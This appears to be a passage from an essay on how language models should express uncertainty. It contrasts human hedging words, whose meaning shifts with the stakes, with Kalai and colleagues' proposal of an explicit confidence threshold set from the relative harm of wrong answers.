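The remaining argument for a human standard is that people are more likely to hedge when the consequences are serious, as a careful adviser should be. But they adjust for the stakes partly by changing what their words mean. Ulmer and colleagues cite an experiment in which people took "possible" to mean a higher probability for deafness than for insomnia, although the two conditions were equally common.

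Kalai's threshold separates how confident a model is from how much harm a wrong answer would do. If a wrong answer does *L* times as much harm as a right one does good, and declining does neither, it is worth answering only when the chance of being right is above *L*/(1 + *L*). The threshold is 50% for a trivia question where *L* is 1, and 95% for medical advice where *L* is 19. A model can report 90% confidence in both cases, yet answer the trivia question and refer the patient to a doctor. People have to choose *L*, because it depends on what they value and who would be harmed. Kalai and colleagues consider it impractical to include real harms in general benchmarks, because they vary with the problem, the application and the users. They propose stating a threshold in every test, even an arbitrary one. A hospital or bank that uses a model would still have to choose its own threshold.
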